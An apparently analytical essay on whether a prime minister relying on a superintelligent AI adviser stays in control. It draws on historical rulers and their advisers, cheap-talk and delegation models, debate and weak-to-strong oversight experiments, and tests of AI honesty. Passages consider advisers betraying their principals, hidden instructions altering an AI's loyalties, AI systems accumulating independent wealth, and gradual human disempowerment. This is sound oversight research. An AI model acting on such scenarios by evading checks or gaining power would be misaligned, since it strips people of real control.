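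Louis XIV had about as much control as any ruler discussed here, but his decisions were not always good for France. In 1685 he ended the legal toleration of Protestants, and roughly 200,000 of them fled. He also left enormous debts from his wars.

In Germany, Otto von Bismarck often got his way with Wilhelm I by offering to resign. In 1877 the emperor wrote "Never" on one of these requests. He had the authority to accept it, but thought he could not do without Bismarck. His grandson Wilhelm II, who came to the throne in 1888 at the age of 29, was willing to rule without him. One of their quarrels was over information. An order of 1852 required Prussian ministers to consult the head of the ministry before advising the king. Bismarck wanted to enforce it, but Wilhelm II wanted to hear from the ministers directly. He forced Bismarck out in March 1890.

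Within days of dismissing Bismarck, his dominant adviser, Wilhelm followed his new advisers against his own inclination. He was willing to renew a secret treaty that Bismarck had made with Russia, but his new chancellor and foreign ministry officials advised against it, and he gave way. Russia had allied itself with France by 1894, though historians disagree about how much the treaty could have prevented.

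| Ruler and adviser | Who decided | Could the ruler dismiss the adviser? | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last Merovingians and the mayors | The mayor | No | The mayor became king |
| Japanese emperors and Fujiwara regents | Mostly the regent | In law, at a price few could pay | Later emperors governed from retirement |
| Louis XIII and Richelieu | Both, with the king choosing between factions | Yes, and he nearly did | Richelieu died in office |
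| Louis XIV and his ministers | The king | Yes | The king governed until his own death |
| Wilhelm I and Bismarck | Mostly Bismarck | In law, but he thought it too costly | The emperor died |
| Wilhelm II and Bismarck | Contested | Yes | The emperor forced him out |

The rulers who could dismiss their advisers had advisers with little power of their own. Richelieu depended on Louis XIII's favour, whereas the Merovingian mayors of the palace had armies and the Fujiwara regents had grandsons on the throne. A superintelligence that only advises has neither, so a prime minister who relied on one would be closer to Louis XIII's position than to that of the Merovingian kings. But an adviser can also become hard to dismiss just by being very useful, as Bismarck did. He had no army of his own, yet Wilhelm I felt unable to let him go.

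These cases show that both outcomes are possible, but they are famous cases and not a random sample, so they provide almost no evidence about which outcome is more common.

### Machiavelli and Weber on the unequal partner

In chapter 23 of *The Prince*, written around 1513, Niccolò Machiavelli tells princes to choose a few wise men, let only them speak freely, question them about everything, and then decide alone. This works only for a prince with some wisdom. An unwise prince can be well advised only if he happens to hand everything to one very prudent man. Machiavelli says that man would govern well but would soon take the state from him. If the prince consulted several people instead, they would disagree, each would think of his own interests, and he would not know how to correct them. Machiavelli concludes that good advice comes from the prince's wisdom, not the other way round.

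Machiavelli's rule that a prudent man who governs for an unwise prince will soon take his state fits Childeric's fate, but it fits the Fujiwara badly, because they governed for two centuries without taking the throne. The rule also assumes that the prudent man is ambitious. An aligned adviser could presumably govern well for an unwise prince for as long as the prince liked. Machiavelli would have little left to warn the prince about, because his subject is how princes keep their states. His rule does not help determine whether such a prince is still making the decisions.

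The German sociologist Max Weber's argument about rulers and their officials applies even when no official wants the throne. In *Economy and Society* (1922), he describes the political master as a dilettante facing an expert, whether the master is a monarch, a parliament or a whole people with the right to vote officials out. Officials know the files and the procedures, and they protect this advantage with secrecy. His examples include Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose decrees against serfdom came to nothing because officials treated them as the whims of an amateur.

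Weber thought an absolute monarch was worse placed to control his officials than a constitutional one, because he had to get his information from them, while a constitutional king could also learn from public criticism of them. A ruler who dismisses his most famous expert still depends on the rest. Weber adds that Bismarck, who had made his ministers completely dependent on him, was surprised to see them carry on calmly after he had gone.

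Aligned advisers would change part of this. Frederick's decrees failed because officials did not want to carry them out. An aligned AI would carry them out, and it would have no wish to hide the files. But the prime minister would still be judging the advice with facts the adviser had selected, a problem Weber's absolute monarch had even when nobody was lying to him.

### Whether good advisers make up for a weak ruler

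Every European king had advisers. If advisers could fully make up for a weak king, a country should have done about as well under an incapable king as under a capable one. Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) tested whether it did in *History's Masters*, using 339 reigns in 13 European states from the tenth century to the eighteenth.

Ottinger and Voigtländer took their ratings of rulers from Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who graded monarchs' intellects in 1906 and 1913 from reference works and histories. Woods also graded how well each state did in matters such as finance, trade, law and order, and diplomacy. Historians may call a king clever because his country prospered, so Ottinger and Voigtländer also measured changes in each state's territory and urban population during the reign, which do not depend on anyone's opinion.

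They also needed a source of variation in rulers' ability that was unrelated to how the country was doing, and they found it in royal marriages. Kings inherited their thrones regardless of ability, and their families had been marrying relatives for centuries. Inbreeding tends to lower cognitive ability, but nobody knew that at the time. For 238 of the rulers, the researchers could calculate the degree of inbreeding, which is the chance that a person's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25% for a child of first cousins and 25% for a child of siblings. Carlos II of Spain had a figure of 25.4%, although his parents were uncle and niece, because their ancestors had often married each other.

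More inbred rulers were less able, and their states did worse. When the researchers used inbreeding to isolate the effect of ability, an increase of one standard deviation in a ruler's ability raised the state's overall performance by about 0.8 standard deviations. It also increased territory by about 16% and urban population by about 14% during the reign. These effects are large, since one standard deviation is a little less than half the gap between rulers Woods thought clearly incapable and those he thought clearly capable. The results were similar when the researchers used only the inbreeding hidden in earlier generations, which the ruler's parents could hardly have taken into account.

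Woods's grades are rough. According to the *Supplement to History's Masters*, a research assistant who regraded 171 of the rulers agreed exactly with Woods on 98 and gave the opposite grade to 20. But the link between inbreeding and lost territory does not depend on the grades.

So advisers did not fully make up for weak rulers. Ottinger and Voigtländer's study has no direct measure of ministers, but its two Spanish examples suggest a reason. It quotes the economic historian Earl Hamilton, who wrote that Carlos II was incapable of governing, choosing ministers or keeping them in power. Carlos III, who was much less inbred, chose capable ministers, and Spain did well. Machiavelli would have expected this. Even with a good general to plan the campaign, a foolish king may still insist on starting it. Abler rulers fought fewer foreign wars and won a larger share of their battles.

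A ruler's ability had no clear effect where parliaments or similar bodies tightly constrained the ruler. For unconstrained rulers, one standard deviation more ability meant about 14% more territory. For constrained rulers, the estimated effect was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. In England, the relationship between the monarch's ability and the country's performance disappears after 1600. This part of the evidence is weaker because only about 5% of the reigns count as constrained, and inbreeding predicts ability less reliably in the calculation that separates constrained from unconstrained rulers.

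If the finding is right, a body that the king could not simply overrule protected countries from foolish kings better than ministers he could dismiss at will. This would make it hard for a superintelligent adviser to prevent a leader's worst mistakes while leaving her able to ignore it, since a bad leader could use the same veto that keeps a good one in control.

The study would probably have a different result if rulers had superintelligent advisers. Carlos II needed some judgement to find a good minister, but a leader who could buy the best adviser in the world, one with a long public record, might need hardly any. Her ability could then stop affecting how well the country did. She might still matter, because whether the country saved its farms or its rivers could depend on which she cared about. Ottinger and Voigtländer measured the effect of rulers' abilities, not their wishes. To find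 out whether rulers with very good advisers were still in control, researchers would have to compare equally able rulers who wanted different things.

### Child monarchs and cleverer regents

A child ruler is a closer match for the gap between people and a superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, feared that people would gradually lose influence to AI systems working for them. The economist Robin Hanson replied in 2019 with *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, in which he asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, looking for people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse, on average, with cleverer agents to choose from, and suspected the child would do better. He added that economic research on agents had not found cleverer ones to be more of a problem.

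Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, replied to Hanson in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* with examples of child rulers who fared badly. Edward V of England was twelve when his uncle and protector deposed him in 1483, and he probably died soon afterwards in the Tower of London. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong also mentioned China's Guangxu Emperor, whom the Empress Dowager Cixi put under house arrest. He argued that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, and that Hanson was relying on courts and rivals to stop them.

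A commenter pointed out that Armstrong had picked his cases from rulers who were deposed. Suppose 200 children inherited thrones and regents deposed 20 of them. If advisers also deposed 10% of adult rulers, being a child made no difference, but a list of the 20 would not show this. The commenter thought equal rates would be some evidence that a wide gap in wisdom does not make betrayal more likely. Armstrong answered that he used child rulers mainly because Hanson had, and that he meant deposition as an example of a failure that economists seldom discuss. The commenter replied that the relevant evidence was how often child rulers lost their thrones compared with adult ones, but neither of them made that comparison.

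A fairer comparison would start from a list of all regencies, regardless of outcome. The *Supplement to History's Masters* counts 65 reigns by regents, about a fifth of its sample, most of them because the heir was too young. One such heir was Alfonso V of Portugal, who became king in 1438 at the age of six. His mother and his uncle Peter governed for him, then Peter alone. Alfonso took over, and Peter died in 1449 fighting the king's army. Louis XIV also regained power from his regents. Leaving out the regencies hardly changes the study's main results, but the researchers did not set out to count how many child kings took power from their regents.

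Armstrong's cases are also weak evidence about cleverness, because force decided both. Edward V's uncle had soldiers and took custody of the boy, and a less clever uncle with the same advantages might have succeeded too. Cixi confined Guangxu in 1898, when he was 27, because he had begun to govern for himself and she disliked his reforms.

Another commenter thought Hanson was answering the wrong question, because cleverer agents might do better on average and still cause worse disasters when they failed, and a single disaster could be enough. This worry about betrayal is reasonable, but it matters less if the advisers are aligned. Even then, Hanson's argument doesn't show that the child keeps control. He asks whether the child would be better off, and a twelve-year-old with brilliant and honest regents could be much better off without making any of the decisions.

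### Aristocrats who owned the capital

Beren Millidge doubts that ownership will protect people from losing power to AI, and cites the history of the landed aristocracy as evidence. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats in most of Europe owned most of the capital and dominated politics. Factories, canals and railways needed huge investments, which should have favored aristocrats because they had so much to invest. Yet within one or two centuries, they had become a minor force at best.

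Millidge gives several reasons why aristocrats did not capture all the wealth that industry created. The best returns shifted from farmland, which aristocrats owned, to factories and mines, often started by people who took out a small loan and reinvested their profits. Aristocrats could not buy a share of all this growth, because most of it was in new firms that outsiders had difficulty finding or buying into. Landlords had also been able to predict what a field would yield, so they could set a rent that took nearly all of the tenant's surplus. Nobody could predict what a new factory would earn, so investors could not take the whole surplus, and the industrialists kept enough to become rivals to the aristocrats. Millidge expects AI systems to build up their own wealth in the same way.

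In his interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud makes a similar comparison and suggests that the English aristocracy ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. In *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990), however, the historian David Cannadine dates the decline only from around 1880. By then Britain had been industrialising for a century, and the great landowners were still extremely rich. Many had coal under their land or growing towns on top of it. Cheap American grain then lowered their rents, and wider voting rights, new inheritance taxes and the First World War caused much of the remaining decline. It seems that owners can benefit for quite a long time from a revolution that other people are running, and still lose their position later.

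Some of Millidge's readers objected that the nobility's heirs are still rich on average. Others replied that hardly any of the old landowning families still live off their land. The first group may have made the reverse of Armstrong's mistake by looking only at the families that lasted.

A stronger objection to the comparison is that the industrialists were working for themselves. One reader asked what would have happened if aristocrats had owned some share of the capital, and the same share of industrialists and workers had cared only about making them richer. The aristocrats would presumably have kept their share, because their own people would have built the factories for them. Owners of aligned AI are in roughly that position. The history of the aristocracy is therefore a better guide to what happens to owners whose AI systems have their own interests, or to people who own no AI.

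### How the English monarchy became ceremonial

Duvenaud also compares people with AI to kings who became figureheads. A critic on LessWrong objected that kings lost their powers largely through violence, and gave examples from English history. Charles I defied Parliament, lost a civil war and was executed. His son regained the throne but had to accept more restrictions. James II defied Parliament again, and it replaced him with a king who agreed to give up much of the royal power. After revolutions in America and France, later monarchs gave up most of what remained without a fight, in order to keep their castles and their lives. The critic thought the true parallel would be AI systems seizing some countries by force while the others surrendered.

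Violence does not explain every transfer of power from rulers to their advisers, though the critic is right about the largest ones. No British monarch has vetoed an act of Parliament since 1708. In 1834 William IV dismissed his prime minister, Lord Melbourne. The replacement, Robert Peel, could not win a majority in the Commons, and Melbourne was back within months. No monarch has dismissed a government since. William had the right to remove his adviser, but using it made no lasting difference because only a minister with a majority could get taxes and laws through Parliament. In *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot wrote that the monarch had three rights: to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. Those are the rights of an adviser, so the monarch and the ministers had more or less exchanged roles.

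This happened because the ministers answered to Parliament and, later, the voters, who gave them their real authority. An AI aligned with the prime minister would not answer to anyone else in that way. If it were aligned with the state or with the company that built it, her position would be much closer to William's.

The critic also conceded that ideas had played a part. Most of the best writers were commoners, kings and aristocrats read them, and some were sincerely persuaded to give up power. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire because hardly anyone else was as witty, even though he mocked people like them. The critic hoped that AI would make witty writing so easy to produce that people could find equally good writing in favour of keeping human control. That could help people who already knew what they wanted, but they would still have to decide which of two very persuasive writers to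 believe.

Duvenaud expects human politicians to become "passthroughs" for AI, and he thinks voters may feel better represented as a result, at least at first. The British king already plays this role at the opening of Parliament, where he reads out a speech his ministers have written, much as Einhard's king gave the ambassadors someone else's answers. Few people in Britain mind, because they can vote out the ministers, but they could remove a politician's AI only by voting out every politician who used it.

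### How an AI adviser would differ from a human one

Human advisers wanted things for themselves and their families. Pepin wanted the throne, Mototsune wanted his full powers in writing, and Bismarck wanted to keep his job. An aligned AI would presumably want none of these, and it would have no heirs to pass its office to. The prime minister could therefore rely on it without much fear that it would depose her, as Pepin deposed his king. But if she stopped using her authority, she might still keep her office while the AI made the decisions, like the emperors who reigned while the Fujiwara governed.

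Rulers benefited from their advisers' ambitions because rivals informed on one another. Marie de' Medici was eager to tell Louis XIII what was wrong with Richelieu. Jean-Baptiste Colbert, who wanted to run the finances himself, collected evidence against Fouquet and gave it to Louis XIV. A ruler who could not audit the accounts could at least compare what rival advisers told him. Aligned AI advisers would have no reason to inform on one another out of jealousy, and if they had similar training, they might also make the same mistakes.

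Some rulers took control only after a powerful adviser died. Louis XIV did so the day after Mazarin's death, and Emperor Uda stopped appointing regents only after Mototsune died. An AI adviser won't die and give a leader the same opportunity. Its developers may replace it, but the new version will probably exceed the leader's abilities by more than the old one did.

The most serious difference between these advisers and superintelligent ones is ability. Richelieu and Bismarck may have been much better politicians than their masters, but all of them had human minds. Richelieu could explain a plan to Louis XIII in an afternoon. When Wilhelm II replaced Bismarck with a general, Germany still had a working government. Louis XIV's methods, such as reading the papers himself and setting ministers against each other, worked because he could understand most of what his ministers did if he put in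 the hours. A prime minister with superintelligent advisers could work just as hard and still understand less of what they did each year.

Even child kings could expect to grow up to match their advisers, but an unaugmented adult will never match a superintelligence. Alfonso V of Portugal was six when he became king and could not have governed, but everyone at his court knew that he would soon be a man with about as much ability as his uncle, the regent.

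## Whether a less able person can check a more able adviser

A prime minister can't grow up to match her adviser as Alfonso V did, but checking an answer can take much less ability than finding it. Few people could quickly name two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051, yet anybody with a pencil can confirm that 83 and 97 do. The view that setting goals keeps someone in charge depends on a good deal of important advice being much easier to check than to produce. The prime minister can follow a recommendation on her own judgment if she can test it, but otherwise she is relying on the adviser, and her control is only as good as her grounds for that trust.

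### An adviser who would always spend a little more

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out economists' standard model of what a person can learn from an expert whose claims she can't verify. The expert knows something she doesn't and sends her a message, and she then takes an action that affects them both. Their aims differ slightly, so the model applies to an adviser that is nearly but not perfectly aligned.

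Suppose the prime minister has a fund of £1 billion and must decide what share of it to spend on flood defences. The right share, by her own standards, is θ, a number between 0 and 1. The adviser knows θ, while she knows only that every value is equally likely. If she spends a share a, her loss is (a − θ)², so big mistakes hurt her much more than small ones. The adviser's loss is (a − θ − b)², so it always wants to spend b more than she would if she knew θ. Let b be 0.05, or £50 million.

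If she believed any number the adviser gave her, it would report θ + 0.05. She would realise this and subtract 0.05, so it would add 0.1 instead, and so on. Exact reports therefore can't be credible. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium (a state in which neither side would gain by behaving differently) the adviser in effect reveals only which of several ranges θ lies in.

At the boundary between two ranges, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages. In his lecture notes, *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), the economist Alexander Wolitzky shows that the boundaries in this case follow the rule

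θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b

Each range is therefore 4b, or 0.2, longer than the one below it. Four ranges would together be longer than 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, too long to fit between 0 and 1, so the adviser can send at most three distinguishable messages.

| Message | What it tells her about θ | What she spends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Between 0 and 0.133 | £67 million |
| Medium | Between 0.133 and 0.467 | £300 million |
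| High | Between 0.467 and 1 | £733 million |

These messages are credible because they are vague. The adviser would like to exaggerate by £50 million, but it has no message that does so. When θ is exactly 0.133, for example, it would like her to spend £183 million, which is as far from £67 million as from £300 million, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

A range of length L adds L³/12 to her expected loss, which comes to 0.0159 for the three ranges together. With no advice, she would spend half the fund, and her expected loss would be 0.0833. If she let the adviser decide, it would overspend by £50 million every time, and her loss would be 0.0025. The square roots of these losses correspond to typical errors of about £289 million without advice, £126 million if she listens and then decides, and £50 million if she hands over the decision.

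### Giving up the final say

The flood example illustrates a more general result. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal does better to let a better-informed agent make a decision than to ask for his advice, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to her uncertainty. The agent's bias changes the decision only a little if he makes it himself, but it causes much of his information to be lost if he has to persuade her.

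With N messages, the prime minister's expected loss from listening is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The second term alone is at least b² when N is two or more, and b² is what she loses by delegating. So in this example she should delegate whenever the adviser could tell her anything useful. She should keep the decision only if b is greater than about 0.289, and by then she would learn nothing from the adviser.

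Better alignment makes listening worse relative to delegating. If the adviser wants to overspend by only £5 million, it can send ten distinguishable messages, and her loss from listening falls to about 0.0017. Her loss from delegating falls to 0.000025. The loss from listening is now about 66 times the loss from delegating, up from about six times.

Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically lowers the principal's expected payoff unless the conflict of interest is extreme, presumably because an agent who fears a veto shapes his proposals to get past it. A rational principal may therefore knowingly give up the power that the refusal test requires, and benefit from doing so.

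If b is zero, the adviser has no reason to distort its reports. It can tell her θ exactly, and she does equally well whether she or the adviser decides. She can keep the final say, but she never has a reason to overrule the adviser, like the approving principal in Aghion and Tirole's model. This works only if she knows that b is zero. If she suspects even a small bias, she will discount what an honest adviser tells her and fail to use some of its knowledge.

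For yes-or-no decisions, the formal right to decide may make no difference. *Accept or Reject* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) models a principal who can only approve or refuse a project. If she has no information of her own, taking advice leads to the same outcome as delegating. Deimen and Szalay get a similar result in a different model, in which the informed party gets its way whoever holds formal authority. A prime minister who signs or rejects whatever her adviser sends is in a similar position. She would have more influence if she knew something relevant that the adviser did not, most likely her own preferences.

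People are less willing to give up control than they should be according to the theory. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) ran a laboratory experiment in which a manager chose one of three projects. Only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favourite paid her 120 and the worker 10, the worker's favourite paid her 10 and the worker 120, and the third project paid each 80. The manager could listen to the worker and then choose, let the worker choose, or rule out some projects and let the worker choose from the rest.

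Managers often made the decision themselves, relying on what workers told them. This worked fairly well, because workers almost always told the truth when interests were aligned and distorted it mainly when interests conflicted. When managers did delegate, they ruled out more projects as conflict became more likely.

A prime minister might keep some control by ruling out the worst options and delegating the rest, but this would be harder for her than for the managers, who had a complete list of three projects. To rule out a superintelligence's worst ideas, she would have to think of them first, or at least describe them well enough for the adviser to recognise them.

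### Economics has few cleverer agents

The decision-maker in Crawford and Sobel's model lacks the expert's private information, but she reasons as well as he does. If he told her what he knew and she believed him, she would know what to do. A prime minister with a superintelligent adviser may lack both the facts and the ability to evaluate the advice.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, looked for economic models of this second kind of gap, partly in response to Robin Hanson's argument about the twelve-year-old monarch. After searching extensively and talking to specialists in contract theory, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a capable firm that exploits the mistakes of the individuals it contracts with.

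Carlier and Davidson discuss a paper in which an employer doesn't realise that a worker can improve his short-term results at the expense of the firm's future. The worker does so, and the employer suffers. They didn't learn much from this, because the harm follows directly from the assumption that the employer is unaware. Nearly all other models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they can't show how often a cleverer agent would surprise her. A small change to a model's assumptions can also completely change which contract is best.

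The literature does help answer the narrower question of what determines an agent's rents (the extra benefit he keeps because his principal can't monitor him perfectly). Rents tend to be higher for complex tasks and lower when agents compete. AI systems may do more complex work than people, but they are also easy to copy, which should increase competition. Carlier and Davidson originally wrote that AI agents would inevitably get some rents. They changed this to say that agents "could" get them after a commenter pointed to a standard model in which interests diverge, monitoring is imperfect and the agent still gets none.

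Hanson replied that people can always object to a theory because its conclusions depend on its assumptions, and that real employers are unaware of many things. He argued that if models that leave out this unawareness had failed to explain real agency problems, economists would have had strong reason to build better ones. That is a fair point about ordinary firms, but no such firm has employed anyone who was better than its managers at everything. Another commenter noted that the post doesn't explain how the search was done, which matters because its main finding is that something is missing.

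More research might still not settle whether the prime minister is in control. Rents measure what a principal loses because her agent has different goals. An aligned adviser would take no rents, but the prime minister could still be approving decisions she doesn't understand.

### Judging a debate between stronger AIs

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a less able judge picks the winner. A judge who can't find a flaw in an argument herself may still recognise it when the other AI points it out.

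In an early test, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories that only the AI debaters could read. People got 88% of the questions right after a debate, compared with 60% without one. However, they lacked information rather than ability, since any of them could have answered by reading the story. The debaters could also show them verified quotations from it.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how well people with differing beliefs about COVID-19 could judge disputed factual claims with help from AI. Some heard two AIs debate a claim, and others consulted a single AI. Debate led to significantly more accurate judgements than consultation, with the largest gain, 15.2%, among people who started with mainstream beliefs. People who judged debates were right 70.1% of the time, while AI judges that imitated people of particular backgrounds and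 beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. If accuracy is the only goal, this is a reason to replace human judges with AI.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) gives more support to human judges. Researchers tested people and weaker AI models on 10 scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to assess. They also had judges answer without a debate, to separate the effect of the debate from what the judges already knew. Debate improved people's judgements. Its effect on the weaker AI models ranged from a significant improvement to a loss of accuracy, and most settings showed no comparable gain.

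*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports better results for weaker AI judges on a different task, scoring a stronger model's answers so that developers can use the scores to train it. It tests whether judges give better scores after a debate than after reading the answer alone or hearing from one consultant. This matters to a prime minister who wants an AI she trusts to check a stronger one for her, though the two papers together suggest that how well a weaker AI can do this depends a lot on the setting.

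The gap in ability between judge and debater also matters. Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how often a weaker AI successfully oversaw a stronger one in several games. Debate gave the best results, succeeding about 52% of the time when the stronger AI was 400 points ahead on Elo, the scale used to rate chess players. That is respectable, since a player with a 400-point advantage should score about 91% in direct play. But in every game, success fell as the stronger system improved, and a superintelligence would presumably be much more than 400 points ahead of any human.

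The comparison between debate and a single consultant may also be misleading for an aligned adviser. In many of these experiments, researchers told the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time, whereas an aligned adviser would argue for whatever it believed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people could consult a strong, usually accurate model. Those who were given further help with judging its answers did no better overall. The researchers knew of no public test in which human judges with a special oversight method had outperformed people openly consulting a modern frontier model.

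A debate gives the wrong answer an able advocate, which does more harm than good if the adviser is nearly always right. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations are correct, and that debating each one would expose six of the ten errors. The prime minister would still make worse decisions overall if the debates also led her to reject more than six of the 990 correct recommendations. By comparison, the judges of controversial claims made about 300 mistakes per 1,000.

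She might still want debates. Two AIs arguing about a dam would tell her which villages it would flood and what else the money could buy, which she needs to know to pass the understanding test. She could also save debates for decisions that would be very hard to reverse. Experiments that score only the final answer don't measure how much a judge understands afterwards, and that understanding may matter more to someone who wants to remain in control.

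### Whether a person improves on a better AI

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together helped when people were better than the AI, but adding a person reduced performance when the AI was better. The losses were mostly in decision tasks, while people and AI did better together at creating things such as text. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of the AI systems were far weaker than today's.

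Tests on doctors show the same pattern with a somewhat later model. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual reference tools scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a 2025 follow-up on treating and managing patients, doctors did better with GPT-4 than without it, but only about as well as GPT-4 alone.

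This is to be expected from the arithmetic of overriding an adviser. Training might help the person, since the doctors in the first study may have ignored good suggestions that they would have accepted with more practice. But accepting more suggestions would move the person's score towards the AI's, and exceeding the AI's score requires knowledge that the AI lacks.

For a while, chess players knew something their computers didn't. In 1998, the year after he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov began promoting games in which each player used a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. They were good at running several programs, noticing where their results differed, and choosing which positions to examine more deeply.

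The programs then became so strong that people could add little. The nearest thing to a continuing test of whether people still help is correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about a move and may use computers. Nearly all the games in its recent world championship finals have been draws. These results show little sign of the advantage that Cramton and Stephen had, though they don't prove that the humans contribute nothing, since two perfect players might draw every game.

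A prime minister choosing between rival advisers would need the kind of skill that people used to choose between moves suggested by chess programs. The skill helped while the programs made different mistakes that a person could sometimes identify, and it became less useful as the mistakes grew rarer and subtler. Chess is an easy case in one respect, however, because everyone agrees that the aim is to win. The humans lost their role in choosing moves, but they didn't need a program's advice about what to aim for.

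### Four ways for an adviser to earn trust

The prime minister can test her adviser even if she can't judge most of its recommendations, as people do with surgeons and pilots. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman describes several ways to test an AI, and he thinks that being able to verify its honesty may be critical to getting any benefit from its advice.

One way to check a more able adviser is to look at its forecasting record. Developers can train a model on data that stops at a certain date and then ask it what happened next. Some subjects provide plenty of cases. For example, what happened to each of a million workers in the following year is largely independent of what happened to the others, so scoring the model on all million forecasts would be very informative.

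A less able person can also check an adviser using tests with known answers. Shulman's most useful example is a newspaper article that contains only true statements but leaves readers with a false impression. Testers could ask readers factual questions afterwards, such as how much wheat Iowa produces, and see whether the article made their answers more or less accurate. The same method could check the summaries that an adviser gives the prime minister, which she otherwise has to take on trust. It would detect a summary that left her misinformed, but not one that left her well informed while making one consequence feel more urgent than another.

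Researchers could also test rules of reasoning in this way, then require advisers to follow the rules that work. Shulman's model is the Registered Report, in which a scientific journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows its results. He says only about half of the studies in prestigious journals may replicate, whereas Registered Reports replicate about as well as they should. The rules work by giving scientists fewer ways to mislead, not by making them more honest.

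A third kind of check is to compare the answers of rival advisers. Shulman imagines computer scientists on the left and the right each training a model to predict accurately. If both models gave the same answer, ordinary voters could trust it without understanding either model, just as people can trust the age of the dinosaurs partly because scientists of every religion agree on it. He would also like people who don't trust a strong AI to have a weaker one that they do trust cross-examine it, since following an argument can be easier than finding it.

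Economic theory gives some support to using more than one adviser. Wolitzky describes a decision-maker with two biased experts who both know the truth. She acts on their reports if they agree, and otherwise takes an action that both experts would hate. Neither can then gain by being the only one to lie. The scheme only works if such an action exists and she is willing to take it, which would be difficult for a prime minister if the action were also bad for the country.

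Wolitzky also shows that a biased expert can be more credible when comparing options than when judging how good each one is. Suppose a seller has two products and wants the customer to buy one, but doesn't care which. The customer would be foolish to believe him if he said both were excellent, but he has no reason to lie about which is better. In the example, learning which is better raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds, and both sides gain. A minister who suspects that her adviser favours spending could ask it to rank the projects and set total spending herself.

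Shulman's last method is to look inside the model. Researchers might find the part of a network that represents its estimate of what is true, rather than what would please the user, and read the answer from there. Shulman accepts that a country that buys another country's software can't reliably find every flaw in it, and he thinks it would currently be very hard to rule out a hidden instruction that changed an AI's loyalties. Most voters couldn't understand a model's code, so they would have to rely on inspectors they trusted.

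### Where the tests run out

Rival advisers are much less useful if they make the same mistakes. Suppose two advisers are each right 99% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, about one in 10,000 of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If each adviser shares half of its errors with the other, about one in 200 will be wrong. That is still a good record, but it is 50 times worse, and the prime minister would have no disagreement to warn her. Companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so independent errors are unlikely. Even models built by political opponents might share the same misconceptions about flood control.

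A good record is also weaker evidence about decisions that come up only once. To be 95% confident that an adviser makes fewer than one mistake in 100, a tester needs it to answer about 300 independent questions without error. Budgets and hospital waiting lists could supply that many within a few years, but there aren't 300 examples of whether to join a particular war. Shulman notes that there is only one history to learn from and that big events are connected. If an AI learns from its developers' corrections that there was a recession in 2008, it also learns a good deal about unemployment in 2009, so its answer about unemployment is no longer a fair test.

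He suggests testing whether an AI given only the knowledge available in 1900 could anticipate quantum mechanics. Success would be strong evidence of good judgement about hard questions in general. But the prime minister would still have to assume that the adviser's skill carried over to her war, and she would have to assume this for the decisions that matter most.

Advice on questions of value is even harder to check, because there may be no established answers to compare it with. Shulman thinks AI could help indirectly, since moral positions often rest on factual claims. For example, people who wanted to bar women from certain professions argued that women did not want to enter them, but he points out that a ban would then have been unnecessary. An adviser with a good record on facts could expose the flaws in many such arguments. Shulman also hopes that rules of reasoning that work on checkable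 questions will work on philosophical ones.

Agreement on forecasts would narrow many disputes without ending them. A minister weighing school closures against deaths could agree with her adviser on every forecast and still not know which plan she wanted. She can at least test whether the advice depends on her values by asking which plan the adviser would recommend to someone who cared more about schooling, and which to someone who cared less. If both plans closed schools for ten weeks, she would know something was wrong, even if she understood no epidemiology. But an adviser could pass this test every year and still, over many briefings, change how much she cared about schools.

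## Whether reliance on advice grows until refusal is impractical

If a prime minister's tests expose a fault in her adviser, she needs to be able to act without its advice. In her first year this is easy, because her ministries write their own plans and she is used to arguing about them. After ten years of good advice, she still has the right to refuse it, but she may have lost the habit, and perhaps nobody in the finance ministry remembers how to draft a budget. The objection that one can always say no applies to a single recommendation, and whether it still holds after thousands depends on how taking advice changes the person who takes it.

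### A model of growing reliance

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI that can affect the world only by sending messages that a person then acts on. Some safety researchers have proposed restricting AI systems in this way, arguing that people could always ignore them. Oberman accepts that a person can ignore the AI in any one exchange and asks what happens over a long relationship.

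In the model, a share e of the person's behaviour follows the advice. In each round she does what the message directs with probability e, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance in the next round is

(1 − d)e + h(1 − e)

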